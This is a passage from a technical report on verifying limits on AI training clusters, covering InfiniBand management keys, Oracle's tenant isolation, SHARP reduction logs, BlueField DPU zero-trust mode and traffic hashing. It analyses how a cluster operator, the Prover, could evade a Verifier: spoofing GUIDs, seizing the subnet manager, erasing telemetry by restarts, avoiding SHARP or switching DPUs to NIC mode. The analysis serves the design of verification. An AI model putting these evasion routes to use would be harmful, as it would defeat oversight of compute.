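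Protection can also expire. When a device receives a wrong key, it alerts the manager and starts a countdown, 60 seconds by default in NVIDIA's software. If the manager does not respond in time, the device returns to level 0 and reveals its key. This lets an administrator recover a network after losing the keys, but an attacker who can keep the manager from responding for a minute may also be able to collect them. The InfiniBand standard allows an unlimited countdown, but NVIDIA's manager changes that setting to 60 seconds when each port has its own key.

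### Elections and failover

A network can have several subnet managers, but only one is in charge at a time. The one with the highest priority, on a scale from 0 to 15, becomes the master. If two tie for the highest priority, the one with the lower GUID becomes the master. The others go into standby and regularly check that the master is still working.

An intruder could try to win this election. NVIDIA's management software, UFM, already runs its manager at priority 15, so a rival can tie with it but not outrank it. GUIDs then break the tie, and a person with full control of a server may be able to change them. Two further settings are meant to prevent such a takeover. The SM_Key, another access token, is a number that managers must share before one hands control to another. The list of allowed managers contains the GUIDs of the ports on which a manager may run. Because this list also relies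 on GUIDs, it is more useful together with a topology file that links each GUID to a particular switch port.

If the master fails, a standby using NVIDIA's default settings checks four times at 10-second intervals before taking over. Training can continue during these roughly 40 seconds because the switches keep their forwarding tables and active ports stay active. OpenSM also has an option to configure a network once and then exit. A 257th port would stay inactive during the gap unless an unauthorised manager activated it. That manager would need the M_Keys or have to wait for the protection to expire after a 60-second countdown, which is only about 20 seconds longer than a normal takeover.

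The standby must enforce the same rule as the master. If it had no topology file, the network would stop enforcing its fixed list after a failover and admit every device. According to NVIDIA's guide to the failover system, UFM copies its configuration files from the active server to the standby. NVIDIA's *High Availability*, part of an older manual, adds that a second failover may not work until this copying is complete, which takes a few minutes. It also advises that the two servers monitor each other over a separate management network, because a fault in the InfiniBand network could otherwise leave both active at once. A Verifier could test whether the standby enforces the rule by forcing a failover and then trying to connect an unapproved adapter.

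### Default settings

Most of these protections are optional. The table compares NVIDIA's defaults with the settings in NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* for securing a network.

| Setting | Default | NVIDIA's advice | Effect of the default on the 256-port cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology file | Off | Available as an extra layer of defence | The manager configures any device it finds |
| Adapters in the default partition | Full members | Limited members | All admitted adapters can communicate |
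| Partition checks at switches | On in both directions | No change | Switches block packets with the wrong partition key |
| M_Key | 0, which disables protection | Random, with a different key for each port | A server that can send SMPs may be able to change the configuration |
| Key replacement | Off | Every 24 hours | A stolen key remains valid |
| SM_Key | 1 | Random | An unauthorised manager can use the known value |
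| Allowed managers | No restriction | A list of GUIDs | Any port may host a competing manager |

Older installations may lack some of the options. NVIDIA's *parameter changes* shows that its subnet manager gained the list of allowed managers in version 5.9.1, the topology file in 5.15.0 and regular key replacement in 5.23.0. The Verifier would need to know the software version as well as the settings.

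### Oracle's GB200 clusters

Oracle had to combine these protections when it added InfiniBand to the clusters of GB200 accelerators it rents out. When a tenant creates a cluster, Oracle's allocation software reserves a unique partition key. Each time the software assigns a server to the cluster, it sends the GUIDs of that server's adapters to the subnet manager, which updates the adapters and the switches they connect to. The software removes the GUIDs when the tenant gives up the server, and regularly compares its records with the subnet manager's. The servers are full members of the tenant's partition and limited members of the default one. The same process could enforce a size limit if the allocation software rejected a 257th GUID.

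Oracle enforces the partitions at both the adapter and the switch. Firmware in the adapter restricts the server to the partitions the subnet manager has configured. The switch checks a packet's partition key again when the packet arrives from a server and when it leaves through another port. If the switch drops a packet because its key is wrong, it notifies the subnet manager, and Oracle's staff receive an alert.

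Because GUIDs can be changed, a tenant could copy the GUID of another tenant's adapter. The manager would detect the duplicate but disable both adapters, because it could not determine which was genuine, and the innocent tenant would lose its connection. Oracle prevents this with a topology file that covers every link. Its manufacturing teams record the GUIDs of switches and adapters while testing each rack in the factory. The allocation software combines these records with the planned wiring and sends the result to the manager. If a GUID appears at the wrong port, the manager disables only that port. The process is automatic and covers replacements for faulty parts, so the file stays accurate without anyone editing thousands of entries by hand.

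Oracle protects the subnet manager by giving every switch and adapter a different management key and replacing the keys daily. Oracle says most InfiniBand networks use one key for all devices. It also runs its manager at the highest priority and requires an SM_Key before any handover.

Oracle wanted the network to remain secure even if the subnet manager was temporarily absent, so it added an SMP firewall to the tenants' adapters. The adapter's firmware takes sole control of the SMP interface and blocks any SMPs that the server's software tries to send. According to NVIDIA's guidelines, an administrator can normally switch this feature off with a single command on the server. Oracle therefore locks the setting with a private key before handing the server to a tenant. It also allows only firmware with a valid signature, so that a tenant cannot install a version without the firewall.

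The firewall allows some management messages because servers still need to request information from the subnet manager, such as the route to another server. A tenant could overload the manager by sending many of these requests, so Oracle limits their rate for each server and for the whole network. It also requires a separate key for sensitive requests. The rate limits may also help protect the M_Keys, since a device can reveal its key if an overloaded manager fails to respond.

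Oracle's account describes a design and mentions laboratory validation, but it reports no measured results from attacks, such as which attacks its staff tried or how many the controls stopped. It is good evidence that a large cloud operator considers the approach practical, but it does not show how the system would perform against a skilled attacker.

Admission at the switch relies partly on the adapter. A switch can check partition keys on data packets by itself, but it learns an adapter's GUID from the adapter, and the partition check does not cover SMPs. In Oracle's design, locked firmware in the adapter stops the server from sending SMPs. If a tenant replaced that firmware, the adapter could send them and report a false GUID. The switches' management keys would still protect the switches, and the topology file would still expose a GUID at the wrong port, but the tenant would have removed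 one layer of defence. A Verifier who secured only the switches would therefore still need some assurance about the adapters' firmware, which attestation could provide on suitable devices. If the operator is the Prover, these locks offer much less protection, because the operator holds the keys.

### Port admission on Ethernet

Ethernet has no subnet manager. Ordinary Ethernet switches learn where devices are from the packets those devices send, so a new server can communicate as soon as it is connected unless the switch requires authentication. Oracle uses 802.1X for authentication on its RoCE clusters. IEEE's *802.1X* (2020) divides each connection into an "uncontrolled port", which carries authentication messages, and a "controlled port", which provides access to the network once the two sides have authenticated each other.

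This check can provide stronger evidence of identity than a GUID or an M_Key. Some 802.1X authentication methods use certificates, and with these the device signs a new challenge with a private key each time it connects. Because the challenge changes and the key never crosses the network, someone who records the exchange cannot reuse it.

After authentication, Oracle's switch connects the server to the cluster that the allocation software assigned to it. However, the identity that 802.1X checks does not have to belong to the adapter. Red Hat's *Configuring Infiniband interfaces for RoCE on Oracle OCI bare metal shapes* explains that servers on Oracle's RoCE clusters need an Oracle helper tool, installed in the operating system, to set up authentication. If software on the server can read the private key, an administrator could copy it to another server. Storing the key in a chip that does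 not release it would prevent this.

To enforce the 256-port cap, the authentication system could accept 256 certificates, each valid at one switch port, and the 257th adapter would be limited to the uncontrolled port. Every server-facing port would need 802.1X switched on. No subnet manager would sweep the network for ports where it was off, so the Verifier would have to check each leaf switch's settings or get them from management software. The Prover could also place a small switch between an authenticated server and the leaf switch, and connect other devices through the open port. 802.1X can work with MACsec, a standard that protects each packet cryptographically. The leaf switch would then reject packets from devices without the session's key. Oracle's description of its RoCE clusters mentions 802.1X but not MACsec.

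## Using in-network reduction as a record or a restriction

Partition tables and 802.1X determine which ports can communicate, but they do not show which ports are working on the same training job. On some InfiniBand clusters, that information could come from SHARP, NVIDIA's technology for adding gradients inside switches. A job must register its adapters before the switches will add its gradients, and the operator can deny a job access to SHARP. NVIDIA describes these controls as a way to share switches fairly among customers. The idea of using them to record or restrict training is inferred from how SHARP works, and the evidence for it here is analysis and calculation.

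### How SHARP adds values inside switches

SHARP comes from Mellanox, a network manufacturer that NVIDIA later bought. *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation Protocol (SHArP)* (Graham, Bureddy and colleagues, 2016) describes a version for small amounts of data. *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) Streaming-Aggregation Hardware Design and Evaluation* (Graham, Levi and colleagues, 2020) adds a method for the long lists of numbers that make up gradients.

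A program called the aggregation manager controls the process. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, it should run on the same server as the master subnet manager. An all-reduce of gradients takes these steps:

1. The manager chooses switches and links that connect the job's adapters and arranges them as a tree, with the adapters at the bottom and one switch, the root, at the top.
2. The job obtains resources. The manager issues a key for that job, and each switch in the tree records which adapters or switches below it will send it data.
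3. The members lock the tree so that no other job can take the switches' buffers. If a switch is busy, the request fails and the other switches become free again.
4. Each adapter sends its values to a switch. A header gives the type and number of values and the operation, such as a sum.
5. Each switch waits for the matching data from everything below it, adds the values and sends a single result upwards.
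6. The root finishes the sum and sends it back down. Each switch copies it to every branch until all members have it.

A leaf switch with 32 participating adapters thus receives 32 streams of gradients and sends only one towards the spine.

Older versions of the software created the trees when the manager started. Since version 3.4, the software has created them for each job by default, and NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* announces that NVIDIA will remove the older method. NVIDIA's *General Information* explains that a first-generation Quantum switch can run only one large reduction at a time, while a Quantum-2 switch can run several, with one active tree per port. The newest switches, Quantum-3, also support SHARP. NVIDIA updates the software often. Its *Release Notes* (2026) dates version 3.15 to June 2026, and two more versions have followed.

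The switches inside NVIDIA's scale-up networks can also add values. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) notes that the third generation of NVSwitch, the switch chip for NVLink, includes SHARP. NVIDIA added support for SHARP in NVSwitch to NCCL, the library that most software for NVIDIA accelerators uses to exchange data (*NCCL Release 2.17.1*). These sums never reach an InfiniBand switch, so the aggregation manager's list of InfiniBand trees would not include them.

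### Traffic in a ring and in a tree

Suppose N members each hold S bytes of gradients. In the ring method described earlier, each member sends

2(N − 1)S/N bytes.

In an ideal tree, each member sends its S bytes to the switch once and receives the finished sum once. The table gives the results for 100 gigabytes of gradients and one 400 Gbit/s link per member.

| Members | Sent per member, ring | Time, ring | Sent per member, tree | Time, tree |
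|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 GB | 2.0 s | 100 GB | 2.0 s |
| 8 | 175 GB | 3.5 s | 100 GB | 2.0 s |
| 256 | 199 GB | 4.0 s | 100 GB | 2.0 s |
| 8,192 | 200 GB | 4.0 s | 100 GB | 2.0 s |

The saving from SHARP levels off near a factor of two as jobs grow. A job with 8,192 members therefore loses almost no more than a job with 256 if the operator refuses to let it use SHARP.

Actual gains depend on the test. In 2016, Graham, Bureddy and colleagues found that in-network reduction cut the time for an all-reduce of only eight bytes on 128 servers from 6.01 to 2.83 microseconds. In later tests with large reductions, Graham and colleagues reached 190 Gbit/s on eight servers with 200 Gbit/s links, about 4.5 times the rate of reduction in software on the servers. This gain exceeds the theoretical factor of two because the software reached only about a fifth of the link's speed, whereas a perfect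 ring would reach about half.

For whole training jobs, the same engineers found smaller improvements:

| Training test | Equipment | Improvement with SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer translation model | Four servers, one 100 Gbit/s adapter | About 10% over a ring |
| Transformer translation model | Four servers, two 100 Gbit/s adapters | 3.7% |
| GNMT, an older translation model | 24 NVIDIA DGX-1V servers, four parallel networks | 18% |
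| VAE, a generative model | 32 NVIDIA DGX-1V servers, four parallel networks | 18% |

The gain in the translation test fell by more than half with a second adapter, presumably because communication then took less of the total time. All four tests ran on hardware from 2020 or earlier and used far fewer accelerators than a frontier training run uses today.

Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues (2026), in *In-Network Collective Operations*, modelled an all-reduce of about 8.6 gigabytes and found that in-switch reduction cut its time from 352 to 151 milliseconds. If the all-reduce took up 20% of each training step, this would shorten the whole step by only 11%. The group, which includes engineers from Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, expects adoption to remain gradual.

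### Logging groups and volumes

An operator can already get a list of group members. NVIDIA documents a request to its UFM management software that returns every active SHARP job, the switches in its tree, and the GUIDs of the adapters attached to those switches. With this list, a Verifier would not have to reconstruct the groups from the packet records of many leaf switches, but would still need to check the GUIDs against the approved wiring.

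The list covers only jobs that are active when it is requested. For a longer record, a Verifier would have to save the list at short intervals or use the statistics in NVIDIA's *sharp_am Telemetry*. These count active jobs by number of adapters, with the top band starting at 1,025, and show how long completed jobs lasted. NVIDIA recommends updating them every 60 seconds. The statistics are off by default, and the historical figures reset to zero whenever the aggregation manager restarts or a standby takes over. A Prover could therefore restart the manager to erase any historical figures that the Verifier had not already copied elsewhere.

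The volume of data reduced is harder to record, because NVIDIA's list of statistics doesn't include it. A separate NVIDIA diagnostic tool can read counters of SHARP packets at each port, and a Verifier could use them to estimate the volume. If each packet contains 4,096 bytes of gradients, one 100-gigabyte reduction produces about 24 million packets from each member. But the same tool can clear the counters. Each message's header also includes the number of values in the message, so new switch firmware could in principle record the volume more directly.

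Even an accurate log would need careful interpretation, for several reasons:

- A member may represent many accelerators. In the original design, each member first adds up the values within its server and then passes one result to SHARP. If each of 256 members did this for eight accelerators, the log would show 256 adapters but the job would have 2,048 accelerators.
- A job may use several groups. In a rail network with eight adapters per server, the accelerators in each position can form their own group, so the Verifier must count all adapters in the job.
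- A Prover could divide a job in two, let SHARP add the gradients in each half and exchange the two sums as ordinary traffic. The log would then show two smaller jobs.
- Reductions also occur when a model answers users. If several accelerators share the calculations for one layer, they use an all-reduce to combine their partial results. The log alone would not distinguish this from training, although a very large group that exchanges the same volume every few seconds for weeks would suggest training.

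The log's most serious weakness is that a job can train without SHARP and leave no entry. NCCL can do the reduction on the accelerators instead, using a ring or another method, and the switches then forward the packets like any others. An Ethernet cluster has no InfiniBand aggregation manager. Some developers may avoid SHARP for technical reasons rather than to escape a rule. Hoefler and colleagues explain that gradients stored in eight bits or fewer need more bits while a switch adds them, because the intermediate sums can exceed the format's range. Sending these wider sums between switches can use up the bandwidth that SHARP would have saved.

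Sparse gradients cause a similar problem. To reduce traffic, each accelerator sends only some of its gradient values, usually the largest. Different accelerators select different values, so the combined list grows at each switch. *Flare* (2021) found that no in-network reduction system available at the time could handle sparse data. Methods that make training possible over slower links may therefore make that training less likely to appear in a SHARP log.

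A rule could require all large jobs to use SHARP. To detect a violation, the Verifier could compare the SHARP packet counters with the counters for all traffic on the same ports. If a server sent 100 terabytes in a day but only 2 terabytes through SHARP, the difference would need an explanation. Legitimate explanations include the mixture-of-experts traffic described below. This check also relies on ordinary traffic records from every leaf switch, so the SHARP log could not replace those records.

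### Refusing reduction to large groups

NVIDIA's software lets cloud operators refuse SHARP to particular customers. NVIDIA's *SHARP in Public Cloud* describes "reservations", lists of servers or adapters that may use SHARP. Once an operator turns this feature on, servers outside a reservation cannot start a SHARP job. A secret key, which works much like an M_Key, stops customers from impersonating the aggregation manager.

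The documented limits cover the number of jobs and the resources available to each customer, but not the size of a group. An operator could approximate a size limit by never placing more than 256 adapters in a reservation. An adapter can belong to only one reservation, so a customer could not form a larger group from overlapping reservations.

This method may already be out of date. NVIDIA announced that UFM's April 2026 release would remove the commands for creating and changing reservations. By default, the aggregation manager now creates a reservation for each InfiniBand partition. A limit on SHARP groups would then have to be a limit on partitions. Partitioning already prevents adapters in different partitions from exchanging any data, so refusing SHARP would add very little.

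Refusing a job a reduction tree also does not stop it. Graham and colleagues designed SHARP so that an application can switch to reduction on the servers if the network's reduction fails, and a job that never gets a tree can do the same. In the 256-member calculation above, training would continue, but the all-reduce would take 4.0 seconds instead of 2.0.

The effect on the whole job is usually smaller. In the earlier 30-billion-parameter example, the accelerators compute for about 1.8 seconds per step. An ideal in-switch all-reduce would take 0.15 seconds, and a ring would take 0.3 seconds. If the servers did not overlap communication with computing, refusing in-switch reduction would lengthen each step from 1.95 to 2.1 seconds, about 8%. With full overlap, it would not lengthen the step. Hoefler and colleagues modelled a case in which losing in-switch reduction would make each step about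 13% longer.

A Prover could make up for such delays by training for a few more days or adding accelerators. Refusal therefore adds only modestly to the time or hardware a large job needs. A regulator cannot increase that effect much, whereas it can set a bandwidth cap as low as the rule requires. Refusals leave some evidence because the aggregation manager counts the job requests it has denied, but a Prover who expects a refusal has no reason to make the request.

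### Why encryption conflicts with reduction in the switch

To add gradients, a switch must read the values in a packet as well as the address it needs for forwarding. End-to-end encryption is meant to prevent this by giving only the sending and receiving servers the key. The switch cannot add the encrypted values instead, because with ordinary encryption the result does not decrypt to the sum of the original numbers.

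Homomorphic encryption is a partial exception, because it allows some calculations on encrypted values. Hoefler and colleagues describe early work on all-reduce with homomorphic encryption but say it is mostly effective for integers, whereas training mainly uses floating-point numbers. The alternative is to give the switches keys. Separate keys for reductions would protect other traffic, but anyone who compromised a switch could still read the gradients that passed through it. The switches would also have to store the keys and replace them regularly, which would add cost and new weaknesses.

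Gradients are commercially valuable because someone who recorded every summed gradient, and knew the model's starting parameters and update rule, could in principle reconstruct the trained model. A Prover would therefore have good reason to object to giving a Verifier access to switches that handle readable gradients. A Prover who encrypts the traffic for security would have to stop using SHARP, so the log would be empty.

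Adapters have an advantage in this respect. Hoefler and colleagues discuss a form of in-network reduction in which the adapters do the adding. Data could stay encrypted as it crosses the switches, and only the local adapter would need the key. The adapters would then also hold the information needed for a reduction log, spread over many more devices than if the switches held it.

### Mixture-of-experts traffic

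Some layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts. For each token, the model selects a few experts and sends the token's intermediate values to the accelerators that hold those experts. The results then return to the original accelerator. Several of the largest recent models work this way. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion.

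If every accelerator holds some experts, each accelerator sends different data to many others, a pattern called all-to-all. SHARP cannot reduce the amount of data sent this way, because the values for each token must reach their destination unchanged and a switch has nothing to add them to.

The volumes can be large. Suppose a token has 8,000 intermediate values of two bytes each, and the model sends them to eight experts on other servers. That is 128 kilobytes per token in each direction, or about 512 gigabytes each way for one such layer and a batch of 4 million tokens. None of this would appear in a SHARP log, and refusing SHARP would not slow it. Training still requires all-reduces for the parameters that several groups of accelerators hold in common, so the log may record only a small part of a mixture-of-experts job's traffic.

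### In-network reduction on Ethernet

A reduction rule would cover more clusters if Ethernet switches had an equivalent of SHARP. Researchers have worked on such an equivalent for years. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019) presented SwitchML, which adds gradients in programmable Ethernet switches and includes its own method for recovering lost packets.

The most detailed recent design is *EPIC* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2026), from a group that includes Alibaba Cloud, Lenovo and the switch-chip company Centec. EPIC works with standard RoCE adapters and puts the new functions in the switches and the communication software. On a test network of programmable Tofino switches, it made collective operations up to 1.59 times faster and training up to 1.38 times faster. The group also estimated the chip area a manufacturer would need and checked the protocol's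 correctness with automated tools, but it did not report a deployment in a commercial cluster.

EPIC has features that would suit a reduction log. A central manager knows the members of every group and installs the tree in the switches. Before each operation, the server's software sends the switches a message with the operation's type and data size. A switch doesn't process the data until this message arrives, and it accepts only the range of packets that matches the declared size. A Verifier with access to the manager and these messages could record each group's members and the amount of data in each operation.

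The gaps in a SHARP log would remain, however. Yuan and colleagues recommend keeping a conventional library such as NCCL as a backup, so a job can run without EPIC, and they leave mixture-of-experts traffic for future work. A common standard is still in progress. Hoefler and colleagues report that a working group of the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry body, plans to start with reduction in switches and may add reduction in adapters later.

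## Enforcing from the DPU in each server

Refusing or logging SHARP affects only the jobs that use it, but a DPU can check every packet that a server sends or receives through it, whatever software produced the packet. The evidence in this section comes from NVIDIA's manuals and announcements, a published benchmark and a presentation by Cisco.

### Signed firmware and attestation

NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs combine the network hardware of an ordinary adapter with Arm processor cores that run their own operating system. Each card also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that the operator reaches over a management network.

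NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes how the DPU checks its firmware. When it powers on, the DPU runs code that nobody can change after manufacture. This code reads a public key from outside the chip and compares the key's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with a value stored in fuses on the chip. If they match, the code uses the key to check the signature on the first piece of firmware. Each piece then checks the next one before running it, and the process stops if a check fails. NVIDIA signs the firmware, so a modified version should not start.

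Attestation lets an outside party check which firmware a DPU is running. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, each DPU receives a certificate during production, which is stored in write-protected memory. At every boot, the DPU creates a private key for signing measurements, along with further certificates that contain hashes of its hardware configuration and firmware. A Verifier would request the measurements, check the signature against NVIDIA's certificates and compare the hashes with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The request can go through the BMC or, with recent firmware, through the server itself.

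NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists the attestation measurements, which include hashes of the firmware for the network hardware, the Arm cores and the security controller, as well as their security settings. It has no entry for the operating system on the Arm cores, the programs running there or the traffic rules. A DPU could therefore pass attestation while its packet filter was off or allowed everything. NVIDIA's reference files leave out the security settings, which differ between devices, so the Verifier would have to record those values during an inspection and look for changes later. The BMC needs a separate check because it has its own root of trust, according to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*.

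Genuine firmware can also contain flaws. Manufacturers regularly fix vulnerabilities in adapters and DPUs, and NVIDIA promises three years of security updates for its long-term software releases. A Verifier would need to set a minimum firmware version and raise it after important fixes. Otherwise a Prover could keep an old version with a known flaw, and it would still pass attestation as genuine NVIDIA firmware. BlueField-3's measurements include hashes of the counters that guard against rollback to older firmware.

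### Zero-trust mode

Signed firmware doesn't protect the rule if the server's administrator can still change the DPU's settings. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three ways to run a BlueField card:

- In NIC mode, the card works as a plain adapter under the server's control. On a BlueField-3, the Arm cores are inactive.
- In DPU mode, the Arm cores control the network hardware, but the card still trusts the server's administrator.
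- In zero-trust mode, the Arm cores keep control and the card restricts what the server can do to it.

The table shows how zero-trust mode limits a person with root access, meaning full administrative control of the server's operating system.

| Action from the server | DPU mode, default settings | Zero-trust mode |
|---|---|---|
| Send traffic that the rules allow | Yes | Yes |
| Switch the card to NIC mode | Yes | No |
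| Install firmware on the card | Yes | No |
| Use RShim, an interface for reaching the card's console and installing its software | Yes | No |
| Take ownership of the network port | Yes | No |
| Read the card's hardware counters | Yes | No |
| Turn zero-trust mode off | Does not apply | No |

The default matters because switching to NIC mode would remove the DPU's filter. A tenant could make that change with one command and a restart, unless the operator had locked the option. NVIDIA calls zero-trust mode the "safest state", but operators have to turn it on. They can also apply several of its restrictions individually, so a Verifier would need to check each one.

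Zero-trust mode protects the DPU from the server but not from the operator. An administrator on the Arm cores can turn it off with one command, and NVIDIA documents another that does so through the BMC. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN Service v26_4* (2026), a deployment guide, tells operators to set the same BMC root password on every DPU that the management software controls, so one stolen password could give access to all of them. An operator who is also the Prover already has the password, so the scheme would depend on who controls the policy keys and passwords.

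A change of mode should at least be detectable, because the operator has to reset the system to switch from zero-trust to NIC mode. A Verifier who polled each DPU every minute would probably notice the interruption, but would have to distinguish it from ordinary maintenance.

### Filtering packets before they leave

When a DPU starts, it blocks the server's network access until software on the Arm cores has loaded its rules. This default is safer than that of InfiniBand's subnet manager, which admits every device if its topology file is missing. However, NVIDIA's standard rules then give the server network access automatically. A governance scheme would have to replace them with rules that reject anything not on an approved list.

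A small switch inside the network hardware applies the rules. The first packet of a new connection goes to the Arm cores, where a program called a virtual switch decides whether to allow the connection. If so, the program writes a rule into the hardware switch, and later packets pass through without using the Arm cores. NVIDIA calls these routes the "slow path" and the "fast path".

This means filtering takes little processing even for training. In the earlier example with a 30-billion-parameter model, each server sends 119 gigabytes per step, or about 29 million packets if each carries 4,096 bytes of gradients. Ring communication reuses the same few connections, so the Arm cores would check only a handful of packets at the start of the job. The hardware can also count the packets and bytes that match each rule. Rate limits work in a similar way, and the engineering company Amodo Design has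 built a bandwidth limiter on a DPU.

The 256-port rule used earlier for InfiniBand could work on Ethernet if every approved server adapter is a DPU in zero-trust mode. Each DPU would hold a list of the 256 approved addresses and drop packets to or from any other address. If the Prover connected a 257th server with a plain adapter, that server could send packets, but the approved servers' DPUs would discard them on arrival.

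The plain adapter could copy an approved address, much as an InfiniBand adapter can copy a GUID. Encryption between the DPUs would prevent this if no other device held the keys. But two servers with plain adapters could still communicate, because neither has a DPU to stop them. A leaf switch could block that exchange at its ports. A scheme based on DPUs needs some other way to verify that every server on the network has one.

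NVIDIA's deployment guide includes a small demonstration of this kind of routing. Two servers, each with a BlueField-3 in zero-trust mode, exchange RDMA and ordinary traffic through a program on the DPU, and each server sees only a standard adapter. The demonstration shows that the DPU can manage RDMA traffic while isolated from the server, but it doesn't test what happens when someone attacks that isolation.

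On InfiniBand, DPU mode also prevents the server from using the standard tools for managing and exploring the network. OpenSM, for example, has to run on the DPU's Arm cores instead. Oracle's SMP firewall on the tenants' adapters has a similar purpose.

### Front-end DPUs and back-end adapters

NVIDIA confirms that cloud providers use BlueField DPUs to manage the front-end network. A server with a correctly locked DPU can therefore still bypass it by sending all its gradients through the back-end SuperNICs.

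Some back-end adapters already contain the necessary processor. NVIDIA's Spectrum-X design for Ethernet clusters uses BlueField-3 SuperNICs on networks that NVIDIA says can have up to 128,000 accelerators. These cards have Arm cores but arrive in NIC mode with the cores inactive. An operator can switch them to DPU mode and then to zero-trust mode.

That would put a DPU directly on the gradients' path, but NVIDIA says that NIC mode uses less power, improves network performance and takes up less of the server's memory. The operator would also have to manage one DPU per back-end adapter. In the 2,048-accelerator cluster described earlier, that means 2,048 DPUs across 256 servers, plus any on the front end. Clusters with ConnectX adapters on the back end do not have this option, because those adapters have no Arm cores to run such software.

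A DPU on the front-end network can still support some rules. Suppose the Prover divides a cluster into pods and gives each pod its own back-end network, with no cables between these networks. Data can then move between pods only through the front-end network, where every server has a DPU. The DPUs could block or slow that traffic without seeing the exchanges inside a pod. This works only if the Verifier can confirm that the back-end networks are separate.

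### BlueField-4 and ASTRA

Each compute tray in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 has one BlueField-4 DPU and eight ConnectX-9 SuperNICs. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA presentation, the tray has four back-end links of 1.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s) each and an 800 Gbit/s connection to the DPU. The back-end links total 6.4 Tbit/s, about 89% of the tray's network bandwidth.

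The DPU governs both kinds of traffic through an architecture called ASTRA (Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture). NVIDIA's technical description separates the instructions that configure an adapter from the data that passes through it:

1. The operator sends a policy to the DPU over the management network, which the tenant cannot use.
2. Software on the DPU's Arm cores turns the policy into rules for each SuperNIC.
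3. The DPU writes the rules into the SuperNICs over a dedicated connection to each one. The server's main processor takes no part in this.
4. An accelerator sends gradients through its SuperNIC to the leaf switch. The SuperNIC's own hardware applies the rules as the packets pass.
5. The DPU monitors the SuperNICs over the same dedicated connections.

The gradients therefore do not go through the DPU. ServeTheHome reports a presentation slide that describes the DPU as owning the "data path", which could suggest that they do, but NVIDIA's technical description is clearer. The bandwidth figures also support NVIDIA's description, because an 800 Gbit/s device could not carry 6.4 Tbit/s of traffic. ServeTheHome also explains that the dedicated connections carry management traffic, so NVIDIA does not need a BlueField-4 in front of every ConnectX-9.

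In the 128-rack Vera Rubin cluster described earlier, ASTRA could reduce the number of devices that hold the policy from 18,432 back-end adapters to 2,304 DPUs, one per tray. The Verifier would still need assurance that each SuperNIC applies the rules it receives, so the adapters' firmware must also be trusted.

NVIDIA compares ASTRA with two other designs. In one, the DPU protects only the front-end connection, and the tenant's server keeps control of the back-end adapters. In the other, each adapter has its own processor, memory and management connection, which NVIDIA estimates takes four times as much power. NVIDIA is arguing for its own product, but the comparison shows why an operator might prefer one DPU to nine separate management systems in a tray.

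The SuperNICs can attest to their own state. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* lists hashes of the firmware and its configuration, and the lowest firmware security version that the adapter will accept. It also includes the status of debug tokens, which unlock functions for diagnosing faults. A Verifier could check whether anyone had applied a debug token since the last reset, but it would need to check regularly because a reset erases that information.

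As with BlueField-3, the list has no entry for the traffic rules. A Verifier would have to get the rules from the DPU and have some reason to trust the software reporting them. The Verifier could also run a live test by having one server send packets to a forbidden address and confirming that they do not arrive. It should restart the DPU during a test to find out whether the SuperNICs keep the approved rules, block all traffic or let everything through.

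According to NVIDIA's BlueField-4 datasheet, ASTRA is available only on "select NVIDIA Rubin platforms" with ConnectX-9 adapters, so it will not help with the many clusters already in use. For the back-end network, NVIDIA describes a version of Open vSwitch, which is software for Ethernet, so an InfiniBand cluster would still need its subnet manager to control partitions.

The public evidence that ASTRA works is also limited. In a live demonstration at Hot Chips, NVIDIA used the DPU to show all of a system's ConnectX-9 adapters and the traffic crossing them. NVIDIA also presented measurements showing that bandwidth grew in line with the number of adapters. Neither ServeTheHome's report of the presentation nor NVIDIA's technical description includes an attempt to break the isolation.

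### Why hashing is harder than filtering

A filter needs only a packet's header, but the short fingerprints suggested earlier for recording traffic are hashes, and calculating one requires every byte of the packet. The Verifier can later repeat part of the declared work, hash the packets that work should have produced and compare these hashes with the recorded ones.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of this idea in 2026. The company wants to put a hashing device behind a network tap that would copy the traffic on a 400 Gbit/s link. Amodo considered BlueField-3 as the device's processor, but the results also show what a similar DPU inside a server could do.

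BlueField-3 has no hardware for standard hash functions such as SHA-256, but its encryption engine can produce an authentication tag for each packet. A tag works like a hash that requires a secret key. Amodo gave the engine each packet as data to authenticate, with nothing to encrypt. The engine processed about 162 Gbit/s, regardless of packet size.

The DPU's memory set this limit. The engine reads each packet from memory, calculates the tag, and writes the tag and a copy of the packet back. At 162 Gbit/s, it handles about 20 gigabytes of packets per second, which creates roughly 40 gigabytes per second of memory traffic. Reaching 400 Gbit/s would require about 100 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth for this task. The test did not use live traffic. On a real link, the network hardware would first have to write the arriving packets into memory, which could reduce the speed further.

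NVIDIA advertises encryption at the full 400 Gbit/s, but that figure is for packets encrypted as they pass through the network hardware, without a stop in memory. Amodo found two reasons why this faster route does not solve the problem:

- The hardware reports only whether a tag is valid. To get the tag itself, software has to copy the whole packet into memory, which brings back the bottleneck.
- The calculation includes a packet sequence number. Two packets with identical contents therefore get different tags, and a Verifier could not match them to repeated work.

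The 16 Arm cores were also too slow to hash 400 Gbit/s in software, and Amodo concluded that BlueField-3 was "not viable" by either method. A server with a 32-core AMD processor hashed live traffic as fast as it arrived on the 400 Gbit/s link when packets were 4,096 bytes, but it could not keep up with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes.

Recorders built from such servers would fill almost 100 racks for the 2,048-accelerator cluster, which has 2,048 back-end adapter links. Amodo estimates that each link would need something like a "2U" server, which takes up two of the roughly 42 slots in a standard rack. Amodo expects custom devices based on programmable chips called FPGAs could be much smaller, but it has not yet tested one.

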